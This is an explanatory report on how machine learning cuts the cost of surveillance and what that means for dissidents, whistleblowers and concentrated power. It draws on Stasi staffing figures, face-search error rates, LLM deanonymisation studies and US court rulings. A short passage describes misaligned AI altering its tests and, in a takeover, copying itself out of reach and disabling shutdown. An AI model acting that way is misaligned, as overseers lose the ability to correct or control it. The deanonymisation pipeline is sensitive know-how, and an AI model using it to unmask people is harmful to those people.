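# Machine learning and the cost of surveillance: effects on dissent and on the concentration of power

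## Background: surveillance, dissent and concentrated power

Surveillance is the sustained collection and use of information about people, usually to influence what they do or to punish them for it. States watch criminals, spies and political opponents, and employers watch their staff. For most of history people did this work themselves, so a government that wanted to watch many of its citizens had to recruit, train and pay many watchers. Machine learning, the branch of computing in which engineers fit a program to many examples instead of writing out its rules, now does a growing share of the work, so the same budget covers more people. The change matters most to people who challenge those in power, such as dissidents, whistleblowers and labour organisers. It also bears on the older problem of how to keep a small group from taking permanent control of a country.

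### The four stages of surveillance

Surveillance has four stages: collecting data, for instance by opening letters or filming a street; identifying the person the data concern; analysing what that person is doing and with whom; and acting on the result, with a warning, a dismissal or an arrest. The slowest stage limits how much surveillance is possible. For example, a police force with ten thousand hours of film and three officers to view it can watch very little of it.

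All four stages once needed human labour. Communist East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) had departments for each. *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook from the Stasi records archive (Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv), lists them. Department M checked the mail. Department 26 tapped telephones and ran hidden microphones and video cameras. Main Department VIII followed people, made inquiries about them, searched their homes and arrested them. A Central Evaluation and Information Group analysed the incoming information, and other departments handled criminal investigations and detention.

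Technology made data cheaper to collect long before it made data cheaper to analyse. Anna Gielas, a historian of science, describes how this happened with cameras in a 2026 essay for the Institute of Current World Affairs (ICWA). The first closed-circuit systems stored no footage, so they were of little use unless someone watched the monitor. From the 1970s, videotape let people watch the footage later, but a person still had to watch it. Software began to pick out complex patterns of behaviour in footage only in the 2010s.

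The newer savings are therefore mainly in identification and analysis. Software can now carry out a face search, which compares one face with a database of many to identify the person. It can also help with deanonymisation, which links an anonymous or pseudonymous account or text to a named person. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, surveys such uses in a range of political systems. Police in several countries use a product called Clearview AI to search faces against social media images. In Xinjiang, in western China, a police platform merges data from cameras, wireless networks and checkpoints and flags individuals as risky. Acting on the results is harder to automate, because an arrest still takes police officers. Acting online takes fewer people. Barez and colleagues report that state-sponsored groups in Russia use automated monitoring to find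 and suppress opposition posts, often within minutes.

### The Stasi as a benchmark

Historians have counted the Stasi's people closely enough to show what mass surveillance cost when humans did most of it. On 31 October 1989, nine days before the Berlin Wall opened, the ministry had 91,015 full-time staff, according to the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv. The same archive's English-language account, the Stasi Records Archive's *The unofficial collaborators of the MfS*, gives about 189,000 informants for that year. East Germany had 16,433,796 inhabitants in 1989, by the count in the country's statistical yearbook, the *Statistisches Jahrbuch DDR 1990* (1990). Division gives these ratios:

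| Group | Number in 1989 | Inhabitants for each member |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 91,015 | 181 |
| Informants | about 189,000 | 87 |
| Both together | about 280,000 | 59 |

Other counts are close to this. The historian Gary Bruce, in Spiekermann's *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014), uses a lower figure of 173,000 informants and looks only at people aged 18 to 80, about 1 in 50 of whom worked for the Stasi. The higher figure comes from a study by Helmut Müller-Enbergs. Before that study, the usual estimate was 174,000, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). Most of the difference is informants run by the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm, with 13,400 in East Germany and 1,550 in West Germany according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records. For comparison, Bruce puts the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, at 7,000 employees before the war, for a population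 more than three times as large as East Germany's.

Many of these 280,000 people did not watch anyone. Guards made up 22 percent of the full-time staff in the 1980s, and typists, drivers, cooks and other support staff made up about another fifth. Only 15 percent were case officers in the narrow sense, which would be roughly 13,700 people in 1989. According to Bruce, about 30,000 of the informants only lent their homes for secret meetings, and about 33,000 others reported on the public mood in general terms. The ratio also omits the factory managers, school principals and landlords who passed on tips without appearing on any roster. In the rural district of Perleberg, at least 40 percent of monitoring operations began with such contacts or with intercepted mail.

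Perleberg also illustrates how much work surveillance took. The district had some 90,000 inhabitants, and its Stasi office had 53 employees in 1989. Of these, 24 did the surveillance, and they ran about 624 informants. In 1987 the officers held 2,787 meetings with informants, more than a hundred for each officer. Someone also had to read the more than 5,000 reports that the informants wrote that year.

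The relevant measure for a comparison with software is the cost per person, meaning the cost to identify or follow one person, or read their communications, for a stated period, including a share of the system's fixed cost. For the Stasi, that cost was mostly wages, and it forced the ministry to set priorities. Jens Gieseke, another historian in Spiekermann, describes how local offices concentrated on a few, above all on stopping people from leaving the country. Attempts to leave accounted for 70 to 80 percent of arrest cases from 1961 on. Many East Germans hardly mentioned the Stasi in later interviews, and Gieseke notes that this may be because it never affected them. Legal scholars use the term "practical obscurity" for this kind of protection, in which finding out about someone is possible but too expensive to do widely.

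A lack of money eventually constrained even the Stasi. Its staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982, but in January 1983, with East Germany in economic trouble, the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered a cap on staff numbers. The Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv finds that the order had little immediate effect, slowing annual growth from about four percent to under two, and that growth stopped only from 1987. Mielke gave tight budgets and small birth cohorts as his reasons, and added that such a large staff was a security risk. A larger staff meant more people who might leak information or refuse orders.

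### Why dissidents, whistleblowers and labour organisers matter

Dissidents coordinate opposition. Protesting alone is very risky and achieves little, but protesting in a crowd of a hundred thousand is fairly safe. Someone has to bring that crowd together by setting a date, finding a room, circulating a text and letting people know that others think as they do. Very few people do this work. In the summer of 1989, the Stasi counted 160 opposition groups with about 2,500 members (*Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*, 1989, German History in Documents and Images). Within months, a mass movement had grown out of a previously quiet population. Organisers are an obvious target for a secret police because stopping 2,500 people is much cheaper than stopping a crowd.

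Courts, parliaments and voters can only check what they know about, and whistleblowers reveal conduct that those in power have hidden. Daniel Ellsberg copied and distributed the Pentagon Papers, a secret American government history of the Vietnam War, and in 2013 Edward Snowden gave newspapers evidence of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Barez and colleagues cite a Dutch system that scored people's risk of welfare fraud and an American one that scored air travellers, and say that members of parliament learned of such systems only after leaks.

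Labour organisers help workers bargain collectively. An employer can usually replace one worker who objects, but not the whole workforce at once. The same is true of a state that depends on its factories, railways and offices. The East German uprising of June 1953 began with a strike by building workers against higher production quotas. The Stasi responded by doubling its network of informants within two years.

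A government or an employer can weaken all three groups without arresting or dismissing anyone. People who think someone may be watching sometimes give up lawful speech or action, which researchers call a chilling effect. The size of this effect is an empirical question, and it depends on both how much surveillance there is and what people believe about it.

### How automated systems find people, and how they err

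A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as gun and no gun, or strike plan and small talk. Most classifiers give each case a score, and the operator sets a decision threshold above which the system flags the case. A false positive is a flag on something the operator is not looking for. According to ICWA, surveillance software in Baltimore flagged a teenager's snack as a gun in October 2025, and police officers ordered him to the ground with their weapons drawn. A higher threshold would produce fewer such errors but miss more real guns.

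Engineers describe this trade-off with two measures. Recall is the share of the people sought whom the system finds. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is in the population searched. If r is recall, b the base rate and f the share of all other people whom the system flags by mistake, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

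Suppose the Stasi had owned a classifier that could scan all 16.4 million inhabitants of East Germany for the 2,500 members of opposition groups, a base rate of about 1 in 6,600. If it found 99 percent of the members and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of everyone else, it would flag 2,475 members and about 164,000 other people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who were members, would be 1.5 percent. Suppose the operator then raised the threshold until the system wrongly flagged only 1 person in 10,000, and the share of members it found fell to 60 percent as a result. It would flag 1,500 members and about 1,640 others, and precision would rise to 48 percent.

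A vendor could truthfully advertise the classifier in its first setting as 99 percent accurate, even though nearly all its flags would be wrong. Those flags would be a very poor basis for arrests, but they would still help a secret police force by narrowing its search from 16.4 million people to about 167,000, or about a dozen for each Stasi case officer. The harm from false positives depends on what happens after someone is flagged, and a government that does not mind punishing the wrong people may not check whether the flags are correct.

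Older text classifiers usually needed many labelled examples of whatever the operator was looking for. A large language model (LLM), a machine-learning system trained on text, can read, summarise and reason about writing, and an operator can ask it questions in ordinary language. It can therefore do some of the work officers once did in reading informants' reports and intercepted letters. It also makes mistakes, and the same base-rate arithmetic applies to it.

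### Concentrated power and takeover

Power becomes concentrated when a small group gains control over important decisions without effective checks by others. In East Germany, for example, the leaders of one party controlled the state, and neither courts nor parliament supervised the secret police that protected them. Power can also become concentrated in a company, or in an elected government that gradually escapes its constitutional limits.

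A human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize control of a state or the world, is more drastic. For example, a president who loses an election might stay in office because automated police and military systems work exactly as he intends and carry out orders that human officers would have refused.

Misaligned AI, by contrast, pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. On a small scale, a system that engineers reward for making a program pass its tests might learn to alter the tests instead of fixing the program. In an AI takeover, misaligned systems gain control against the will of humans, for instance by copying themselves to computers their operators cannot reach and then disabling their shutdown mechanisms. Either kind of takeover could end in lock-in, a state of affairs that those living under it can no longer change.

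People disagree about which dangers cheap surveillance increases, and by how much. Some argue that the high cost of watching people protected dissent, and that machine learning is removing this protection. Others worry most about obedient AI, which could let a few people take and keep power without the soldiers, officials and informants that earlier rulers needed. A third group thinks misaligned AI is the greater danger, because it could take control away from everyone, including rulers. Sceptics reply that cheap surveillance does not bring lasting control, since a regime can know a great deal about its people and still fall.

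## How machine learning lowers the cost of watching one person

Tracking a suspect became much cheaper before modern machine learning played any part. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what American federal agents would spend to track one person's movements by eight methods. The estimates ranged from $275 an hour for a team of five cars to about four cents an hour for location data bought from a phone company. Neither figure includes the cost of identifying the person to follow or of interpreting the data, and machine learning has since reduced both costs.

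### Following a car or a phone

The estimates were a response to *United States v. Jones* (2012), a Supreme Court case about a GPS device that police attached to a suspect's car and monitored for 28 days. All nine justices found that this was a search under the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the state. Justice Samuel Alito argued in a separate opinion that privacy had once depended mainly on practical obstacles. He wrote that four weeks of constant monitoring would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, but he did not estimate the cost.

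Bankston and Soltani calculate the cost of following a suspect from the hourly cost of an FBI agent. An agent costs about $130,962 a year in pay and benefits and works about 2,600 hours, which comes to about $50 an hour. Following someone for long without being noticed takes about five agents, placed so that one of them has a clear path whichever way the suspect turns. Five agents cost $250 an hour, and running their five cars adds $25 an hour.

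Tracking a car with a GPS device requires agents only to install and remove the device. Two agents spend an hour on each task, which costs $200, and the tracking service charges $40 a month. The total is $240 whether the device stays on the car for a day or four weeks. Phone tracking requires no agents in the field, so it costs whatever the phone company charges. In 2009, Sprint charged $30 a month for each person tracked and T-Mobile charged $100 a day.

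| Method | Cost per hour over 1 day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275.00 | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10.00 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone, T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone, Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The large saving comes when nobody has to stay on duty. A beeper, a small radio transmitter hidden on the car, reduces the team from five agents to two, but those two still have to drive behind the suspect day and night. With GPS the agents can go home, so the saving grows the longer the tracking lasts. In *The Cost of Surveillance*, a summary of the work on his website, Soltani says that GPS tracking is 28 times cheaper than assigning officers to follow someone, which matches the figures for a single day. Over four weeks it is 770 times cheaper.

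Bankston and Soltani use these figures to argue that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and that the Fourth Amendment should apply, if it costs a tenth as much as the older one or less. This test fits the Supreme Court's record. In the 1980s the justices allowed the police to follow a beeper along public roads, which over four weeks costs about 40 percent as much as following someone with five cars. The justices later objected to GPS tracking, which costs about a three-hundredth as much as following a beeper.

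The authors concede that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. The result also depends on which older technique a court picks for the comparison. If two successive techniques each cut the cost fivefold, surveillance would become 25 times cheaper, but neither would fail the test if judges compared each technique only with its predecessor. The authors try to avoid this by grouping techniques into generations, with GPS and phone tracking in the same one, but judges would still have to decide where a generation begins.

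The estimates leave out two costs that count toward this report's measure of cost per person. They exclude equipment and other fixed costs, on the ground that agencies spread these over many cases, and the time someone spends reviewing the results. Reviewing one suspect's results costs little compared with a pursuit, but if the state tracked a million suspects at four cents an hour each, reviewing would be nearly the whole cost, because the state would have to hire people to read a million location histories.

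### Searching for a face

A phone's location does not show who is in a photograph of a demonstration. Until recently, identifying those people meant showing the picture to others who might recognise them.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) tests of face recognition software, describes how the software matches faces. The program first finds the face in a picture and aligns it. A neural network, a kind of machine-learning model, then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. Engineers train the network to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and different templates for pictures of different people. A second program compares two templates and scores their similarity. If the score is above the operator's threshold, the system treats the two pictures as showing the same person.

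In a face search, the program compares the template of the unknown face with the templates of everyone in a database. It needs to compute the database templates only once, so each new search is mostly arithmetic on lists of numbers. A human who compared one photograph with 12 million others, at one second each, would need more than 3,300 hours, which would cost about $67,000 at $20 an hour. Grother puts the number of faces a person can remember at roughly 5,000, while software can search a database of any size if the operator has enough computers.

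Operators run face searches in two ways. A detective with a picture from a crime scene may ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight, and look through them. If the person in the picture is not in the database, all eight will be wrong. An airline using face search at a boarding gate cannot have staff look through eight candidates for every passenger, so it sets a high threshold, and the system returns a name only when the similarity score exceeds it. A camera that checks passers-by against a list of wanted people also has to work this way.

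### Why errors grow with the database

NIST reports two error rates for face search. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return them, so it equals one minus recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of searches for people *not* in the database that return somebody anyway.

False alarms become more likely as the database grows, because every additional face is another chance for a stranger to look similar enough. If q is the probability that the software wrongly matches two different people, and it compares the unknown face separately with each of N people, then

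false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − q)^N

which is close to N × q while that product is small. Suppose q is one in a million, which is roughly the rate that Apple claims for unlocking its phones. With 1,000 people in the database, 1 search in 1,000 would produce a false alarm. With 100,000 people, almost 1 in 10 would. With 12 million, nearly every search would, and it would return 12 wrong people on average. A higher threshold prevents this, at the cost of more misses.

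NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an invented example in which the software wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million. If a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, about 1 in 5 searches for a woman who is not in it return a false match, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 for a man, even though it holds fewer women.

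Some developers have found ways to avoid this problem. Their software may adjust each score according to how the face compares with the rest of the database, or organise the templates so that it can search them without making every comparison. According to NIST, false alarms for some of these algorithms do not increase with the size of the database. The formula therefore describes only the simplest design, and a buyer has to test the particular product.

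### How accurate face search is now

Face recognition has become much more accurate in a decade. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them strongly. He also placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a database of 12 million other people and searched for it with other pictures of himself, using ten algorithms. Some searches ranked him first with a high score, including one that used a picture in full profile, but a few other pictures failed. This demonstration with one face gives no error rate, but it shows that even a poor picture can now be enough to identify someone.

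ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 percent of the people it should have found in NIST's test. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August 2026 that it ranked first in NIST's search of 12 million police photographs and that it had cut its errors in matching visa and border photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. The company is describing its own product, and the announcement gives no error rates.

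Grother says a search with a leading recent algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. He adds exceptions, such as twins and partly covered faces. A government that issues identity cards already meets the first two conditions for most adults. The quality of street images is harder to control, because people turn away, stand in shadow or appear as a few blurred pixels.

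Young people are also harder to find, because their faces change quickly. In a test with a database of 1.6 million people, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men whose stored photograph was taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers. Results were best for people between 30 and 60.

False alarm rates differ much more between groups than miss rates do. With one algorithm, NIST found that East Asian women who were not in the database set off false alarms about 200 times as often as European women, partly because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of European women, so a buyer can avoid most of the problem by choosing the algorithm carefully.

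Even a low false-alarm rate creates work when almost nobody in a crowd is on the watchlist. If a station camera with a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent scans 50,000 people in a day who are not on the list, it raises 100 false alarms, and someone has to check each one.

### Naming an anonymous writer

Face search identifies people who appear on camera, but many critics of a government or an employer are known only by a username. An investigator can often identify them from details they let slip, such as a former job, a home town or an unusual hobby, but this takes hours, so it has been worth doing only for important targets.

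Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether large language models (LLMs) could do the same work. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers already knew who they were. They used an LLM to summarise each user's posts and remove names, usernames and links. They then gave the summary to an LLM agent, which could search the web and choose its own next steps, and asked it to identify the person.

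The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and made no guess in nearly all the others, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Including failed attempts, each correct name cost between $1.50 and $6.

The automated agent reportedly did in minutes what could take a human investigator hours. At $50 an hour, the rate for an FBI agent in the tracking estimates, even two hours would cost $100, which is 25 times the cost of the most expensive automated attempt. Bankston and Soltani limited their test to location tracking, though they hoped it would be useful for other techniques. Under their test, using the automated agent would easily count as a new intrusion.

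#### The four-step version

An agent that searches the open web is hard to study, because nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the model and how much from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that compares one fixed set of profiles with another. It has four steps:

1. Extract. An LLM reads a person's posts and writes a short profile, with details such as their work, education and interests.
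2. Search. Software converts each profile into a list of numbers, much like a face template, and finds the candidates with the most similar lists.
3. Reason. A cheap LLM picks the best match from the top 100 candidates, and a more capable one checks that match against the full profiles.
4. Calibrate. The system gives each match a confidence score, and the operator sets a threshold below which it makes no guess.

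The system keeps costs down by first comparing lists of numbers for all the candidates, which is very cheap. It then uses the expensive model on only one pair of profiles for each person.

The researchers gave this system 987 LinkedIn profiles and asked it to find the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. For comparison, they adapted an older method that other researchers had used to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film-review profiles. That method needs structured data, such as a list of employers or programming languages, and cannot use the rest of what people write.

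| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The right-hand column matters most to anyone who wants to act on the results. When the operator accepts only 1 wrong name in 100, the older method finds almost nobody, while the full system finds nearly half. Most of that gain comes from the reasoning step, in which the LLM detects that two generally similar profiles disagree on a detail or share a very unusual one.

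Recall also falls slowly as the number of candidates rises. At 90 percent precision, recall was 68 percent with 1,000 candidates and 55 percent with 89,000. The projected figure for a million candidates is about 45 percent, but no set that large was tested.

#### How far the results carry over

People who link their forum account to their professional profile are not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues say that these users are much easier to identify than most people with pseudonymous accounts, even after names and links are removed, so the study's recall figures may be too high. They argue that precision should hold up better, because a well-calibrated system would decline to guess about ordinary users rather than guess wrongly more often. This is plausible but hard to check, because researchers cannot confirm a guess about someone who has kept their identity secret.

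Their other experiments show that the system can match more people when they reveal more. In one, the researchers separated Reddit users' posts in a large film forum from their posts in several smaller ones, then had the system match the two halves using only the films discussed. It matched 2.8 percent of users at 99 percent precision and 8.5 percent at 90 percent precision. At 90 percent precision, it matched 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

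One test did involve people whose names had been withheld. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with identifying details partly removed. The agent examined 33 interviews in which the scientists talked about past research. It proposed 11 names, and the authors judge 9 of them correct but could not fully confirm them. An earlier study of the same interviews, by a researcher named Li, had used a similar approach to identify 6 of 24 scientists. The two results support each other, but scientists who describe published research are unusually easy to identify.

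Lermen and colleagues cite a contrary result from Nyffenegger and colleagues, who found that even the best LLMs struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia articles. Lermen and colleagues' own results will be difficult to check independently, because they withheld their code, exact prompts and data to avoid helping people who would misuse them.

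The authors conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. Their evidence supports this for people who write a lot about their work and lives under one name. It is much weaker for people who post rarely and reveal nothing about themselves, as a careful whistleblower is more likely to do than a typical forum user. Yet a state that searches widely can do harm even if it identifies only a small share of the people it is looking for. The authors estimate that if only 1 account in 10,000 had a match among the candidates, their system could still find about 9 percent of those matches, with 90 percent of its answers correct.

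### What a year of watching costs

All of these costs fit into one formula for the yearly cost per person:

C = F/N + m + p × h

F is the system's fixed cost per year, including computers, software and the staff who run it, and N is the number of people it watches. m is the machine cost per person, such as the price of having an LLM read their messages. The system passes a share p of the people to a human reviewer, and each review costs h.

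As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a government spends $200 million a year on a system that watches 10 million people. The machine cost is $2 per person. The system refers 1 person in 1,000 to a human analyst, who spends ten hours on the case at $20 an hour. Then

C = $200,000,000 / 10,000,000 + $2 + 0.001 × $200 = $20 + $2 + $0.20 = $22.20

If a human read each person's messages for one hour a week instead, at the same wage, it would cost $1,040 per person a year, or 47 times as much. Reading 10 million people's messages at that rate would take 250,000 full-time readers, nearly three times the Stasi's full-time staff in 1989. The automated system would need about 50 analysts for its 10,000 referrals, plus the people who run it.

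Companies charge for LLMs by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A person who reads 240 words a minute for an hour a week reads about 750,000 words a year, or a million tokens. The $2 machine cost is realistic if a model can read that much, and write its short summaries, for no more than $2 per million tokens. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for a harder job with many web searches, so $2 would buy roughly one such investigation per person per year.

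The comparison with human readers depends little on this figure. If the model cost ten times as much, m would be $20 and the total $40.20. If the government ran a $4 investigation of every person every month, m would be $48 and the total $68.20, still a fifteenth of the cost of the human reader.

The cost of human review depends on the share of people the system flags. At 1 in 1,000, review costs 20 cents per person. At 1 in 10, it would cost $20, as much as the fixed cost. An operator can prevent this by raising the threshold for flagging someone, and NIST notes that face-search operators sometimes set the threshold to limit how many candidates reach their human reviewers. A higher threshold also makes the system miss more real targets, so the number it misses then depends on the budget for analysts.

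### Who gains from high fixed costs

In the illustration, $20 of the $22.20 is fixed cost. The cost per person therefore depends mainly on how many people the system watches, as the same numbers show for other values of N:

| People watched | Fixed cost per person | Total cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $20,002.20 |
| 100,000 | $2,000 | $2,002.20 |
| 1 million | $200 | $202.20 |
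| 10 million | $20 | $22.20 |
| 100 million | $2 | $4.20 |

The human readers would be cheaper for watching fewer than about 193,000 people. A small town or an ordinary employer would therefore have no reason to build such a system, but a large state or a company with hundreds of millions of users would. Once the system exists, watching each additional person costs only $2.20, so its owner saves very little by leaving anyone out. The Stasi's local offices had a reason to limit their targets, since each new one took up officers' time.

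Bankston and Soltani wrote that the cost of tracking each person approaches zero as the number of targets grows. In the formula, it instead approaches m + p × h, here $2.20. The table somewhat understates the cost per person for the largest systems, because fixed costs rise in practice when a system stores and processes data on ten times as many people.

Smaller organisations can avoid the fixed cost by renting from a vendor, which develops its software once and sells it many times. IDEMIA Public Security, for example, says it serves 600 government agencies. Lermen and colleagues used only commercially available models and ordinary web services, and they think a moderately resourced attacker could do the same. An employer who wants to identify one anonymous critic can therefore pay a few dollars to do so without building anything. Large organisations keep their advantage in watching everyone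 continuously, which takes a steady supply of data as well as software.

### What stays expensive

That supply of data can cost more than the analysis. Lermen and colleagues worked mostly with public posts, and face search works only if the operator has a named photograph of the person. Location histories and private messages belong to companies that may charge for them, refuse to share them or encrypt them. At Sprint's 2009 price of $30 a month, tracking the phone of everyone in the illustration would add $360 a year per person and raise the total from $22.20 to $382.20. A government that owns the phone network, or can order the companies to hand over everything, avoids most of that expense. The price of data depends largely on law and politics, and much less on machine learning.

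Checking the results also remains slow. Police in Michigan arrested Robert Williams, and police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks, after face searches wrongly matched them to suspects. Human reviewers are supposed to catch such errors, but a search of 12 million faces picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect, and people are poor at telling unfamiliar faces apart. Grother finds that software is now far better at this than humans, especially tired, hurried or untrained ones. Reviewers help most when they use other information, such as where the person was at the time. Gathering that information is ordinary detective work and costs about as much as it always has.

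Stopping someone costs even more, and the formula leaves out the cost of the officers who make an arrest and the guards who run a prison. An agency that wants its own people close to a suspect still has to pay for them. Bankston and Soltani estimate that five agents covertly following someone on foot cost $6,000 a day, which would pay for watching 270 people for a year in the illustration. An agency that has both the agents and the cheap system can use the system to decide whom the agents should follow.

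## The view that high cost protected dissent

Some judges, legal scholars and technologists argue that people were free to dissent largely because watching them was expensive, and only partly because the law forbade it. An American police officer has long been allowed to stand in a public street, note who enters a union hall and follow one of them home. Police seldom did this for long because it took too many officers. If software does the work, they can watch far more people without breaking any rule. Power then moves from citizens to the state without a legislature voting for it.

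On this view, high cost had an advantage over law as a safeguard, because a government can repeal or ignore a statute but cannot avoid paying its officers. It therefore gave some protection even in East Germany, where no court supervised the Stasi but the agency still had to set priorities because of its wage bill. The safeguard's weakness is that it arose without design, so nobody has a duty to replace it.

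High cost never protected everyone equally, though. A secret police force with a tight budget spends it on watching the people it fears most, so high cost did little for well-known opposition leaders. It mainly protected people the police had not yet noticed, including those who might later join a protest or leak a document.

### Practical obscurity in American courts

The term "practical obscurity" comes from *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), in which journalists asked the FBI for its record of one man's arrests and convictions. Much of this information was already public but was scattered among courthouses and police stations. The Supreme Court let the FBI withhold the compiled record, reasoning that a single file threatens privacy in a way that scattered papers do not.

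The Supreme Court's *US v. Jones* (2012), which concerned 28 days of GPS tracking, raised the same issue for police surveillance. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion avoided it by relying on the officers' physical intrusion on the car, a ground that would not protect someone whom the police tracked through a phone. Justice Alito, writing for himself and three others, relied on cost. He reasoned that people had expected that the police would not, and mostly could not, record a car's every movement for weeks, so doing this cheaply violated a reasonable expectation of privacy. He left open whether the same applied to extraordinary crimes, because the police might have paid for long tracking in those cases anyway.

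Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that because GPS tracking is cheap and secret, it avoids two ordinary checks on police abuse, "limited police resources and community hostility". The government can store the records and search them years later. She also warned of a chilling effect on speech and association.

Scalia pressed Alito on why the police would violate the Constitution by obtaining cheaply the same information they could lawfully obtain at greater expense. Under the Court's earlier decisions, a large team of agents could lawfully have followed Jones by sight for four weeks. Those who think cost protected freedom would answer that cheaper tracking gives the police more power. When pursuit was so expensive, police who were allowed to follow anyone could follow only a few people, but with GPS devices they can follow thousands. Bankston and Soltani tried to turn this answer into a rule with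 their tenfold test.

Alito saw another problem with his own approach. If the law protects only the privacy that people expect, its protection will shrink as surveillance becomes cheaper and people get used to constant tracking. He thought legislation might be the best solution and pointed out that Congress had passed a comprehensive statute on wiretapping.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court considered tracking that involved no physical intrusion. Investigators looking into a series of robberies had obtained phone company records with 12,898 location points for one suspect, about 101 a day. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government could get such records at practically no expense. The records also went back up to five years, so the police did not have to decide in advance whom to follow. Because the companies logged every phone, the new capacity "runs against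 everyone". The Court held that obtaining the records was a search, for which the police generally need a warrant.

The Supreme Court decided the case five to four, and SCOTUSblog's *Carpenter v. United States* lists Alito among the dissenters. A judge can agree that the high cost of surveillance once protected privacy and still doubt that the courts should replace that protection.

Orin Kerr, an American legal scholar, had already proposed a general explanation for such rulings in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011). He argues that courts restore the earlier balance by tightening the rules when a new technology gives the police more power and loosening them when it helps criminals. For example, the Supreme Court required a warrant for thermal cameras that detect heat inside a home, but let police search cars without one because a driver could leave before a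 judge signed it. *Carpenter* fits the first half of the theory, since the Court said there that it had tried to preserve the degree of privacy that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted.

The falling cost of surveillance matters more because courts can take years to restore the balance. Google received its first warrant for data on all phones near a crime scene in 2016 and more than 11,000 such warrants in 2020, but the Supreme Court did not rule that obtaining this data is a search until *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. By then Google had moved the data to users' own devices and said it could no longer answer these warrants.

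Other systems have grown without specific rules. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, a law review article, examines police centres where software lets officers search a city's camera footage for every red hat or white van. Some cities, such as Chicago, have linked more than 32,000 cameras. The article finds no federal, state or local legislation on the use of these centres. Kerr's theory also concerns only the American constitution, which does not bind private employers or foreign governments.

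### From following people to understanding them

*Jones* and *Carpenter* were about where people went. Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, argues that AI removes a separate limit on learning what they say. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, an essay on his blog, he imagines hiring a private detective either to put someone under surveillance, which means reporting where they went, whom they met and what they bought, or to spy on them, which means planting a microphone and reporting what they said. The word "surveillance" usually covers both, but Schneier separates them because they became cheap at different times.

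The internet made it cheap to collect information about people, because phones, bank cards and apps routinely record what they do. Spying stayed expensive even where governments could easily collect conversations, because someone still had to listen to them and make sense of them. Censors could search for forbidden words, but this was crude and easy to evade. An LLM can summarise a conversation or sort millions of them by topic, so a person no longer has to listen to each one.

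Schneier calls the result mass spying. An operator could ask who has discussed a certain subject in the past month, or look for someone who gives similar instructions to several people and then for the people they pass them on to. The second search would reveal an organisation's structure without anyone supplying a name or a keyword, which is particularly dangerous for people who organise strikes and protests.

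The essay gives no error rates. Schneier admits that the tools miss things and make mistakes, but replies that human listeners do too, and that they can't be copied a million times. Accuracy would also depend on whom the search is meant to find. Before a large lawful march, many people say openly that they are going, so a search for them could be fairly precise. Few people plot serious crimes, and those who do try to hide it, so most of the people flagged by a search for them might be innocent. Mass spying may therefore work better against open dissent than against the crimes that governments would cite to justify it.

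In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the US constitution would probably allow the government to record all conversations in public places, such as on street corners. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so many recordings. AI could transcribe and interpret them, and build up a picture of the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. If he is right about the law, the main obstacle to this kind of surveillance was the cost of labour.

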